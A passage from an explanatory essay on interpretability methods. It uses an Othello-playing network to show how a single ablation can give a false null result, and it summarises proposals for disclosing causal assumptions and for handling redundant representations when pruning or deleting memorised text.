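| Extra loss when the "just flipped" code is removed too | – | – | 0.04 |
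| Edit E5 to the mover's own colour | – | – | 5.80 |

The first removal gives a null result for E5 at both stages, but it also barely affects the control square, so the researcher can't conclude anything yet. A new probe reads E5 from the ablated activations with 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common state. More thorough erasure brings this down to 51%, but later layers restore the state, which another new probe reads with 93% accuracy after layer 7.

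When the state is erased at later layers and earlier positions, the control square now shows the expected effect, and F5 falls by 1.40 in the middle of the game. Random directions of the same size lower it by only 0.05. The original null result for moves 15 to 30 was therefore a false negative.

The null result holds for moves 45 to 58. Neither freezing the components that respond nor removing the separate code for discs that the latest move flipped makes much difference, and every interval lies inside the margin. A researcher who stopped here would probably report that the network doesn't use E5 late in the game.

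The edit contradicts this, because giving E5 to the player about to move makes F5 illegal and lowers F5's logit by 5.80. A random edit of the same length lowers it by 0.30. The researcher then collects 400 late-game positions where F5 looks playable but is illegal because E5 already belongs to the player about to move. Erasing E5's state in these positions raises F5's logit by 4.90.

From move 45 to move 58, the network doesn't need its record of E5 to predict a legal F5 to within 0.2 logits, but it does use the record to rule out an illegal F5. If the edit and the last test had also stayed within that margin, the researcher could have called the record unused for F5 at this stage, under these interventions. Other moves that depend on E5 would still need their own tests.

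### What to disclose

"The network doesn't use this representation" is a causal claim, and it depends on assumptions that the measurements can't check by themselves. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that any interpretability paper making a causal claim should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
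3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

They mention null results directly. An ablation without an effect, they note, may mean that the network spreads the representation over many components, not that it has no such representation. For the E5 verdict, the main assumptions would be:

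- The erasure removed every copy that later layers could use. A more flexible probe that still read E5, and whose reading predicted the moves, would count against this.
- No untested component replaced the lost information. A larger effect from a new joint ablation would count against this.
- F5's logit captures the behaviour in question. The test on illegal moves shows how easily this assumption can fail.

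In their main audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a set of 30 papers, but the coders read only the titles, abstracts and basic details of those. An abstract can't show whether the full paper has such a section, so the smaller audit is the better evidence. The two coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging partial disclosure. The proposal doesn't depend on the exact counts, because readers need the assumptions regardless.

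*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that authors should report every explanation the evidence leaves open rather than choose one. After a null result from a single ablation, the representation may be unused, the network may have a second copy, it may restore what was removed, or other components may compensate for the loss. A full report would also give the equivalence margin and when the researchers chose it, the result for the positive control, the replacement values, the frozen components, and all the squares and outputs tested. A researcher who tests 60 squares at the 5% level, each with an effect exactly at the margin, should expect about three to pass as equivalent by chance.

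### When a small total effect is enough

Someone with a practical aim may not need to do all this work. Mueller, who otherwise warns against overlooking redundant causes, accepts that only components with a direct effect on the output may matter when pruning or editing a network. If removing a head barely reduces performance on the relevant inputs, an engineer can delete it without knowing whether it was unused or had a backup.

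A broader version of this view judges interpretability by its results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a proposal by Nanda and others to choose tasks where success would advance a larger goal, and to measure progress by behaviour on those tasks instead of by internal measures. Lin and Liu don't object to papers that treat interpretability as engineering, provided the papers avoid causal language. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical outlook, but argues that a test of usefulness can also give false results without controls and estimates of uncertainty.

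The practical argument is sound for removing one component, but it doesn't extend to removing several. If a network has two standing copies of a representation, a list of safe deletions would include both, yet deleting both would destroy the output. The engineer can avoid this by measuring effects again after each deletion. The final network also needs testing on the full range of inputs it will receive, since a backup may matter only on some of them.

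Ablating a part of the model does not help to delete information, such as memorised text, if the ablation has only a small total effect. If the model still recites the text afterwards, the deletion has failed, whether or not the model ever used the part that was removed.
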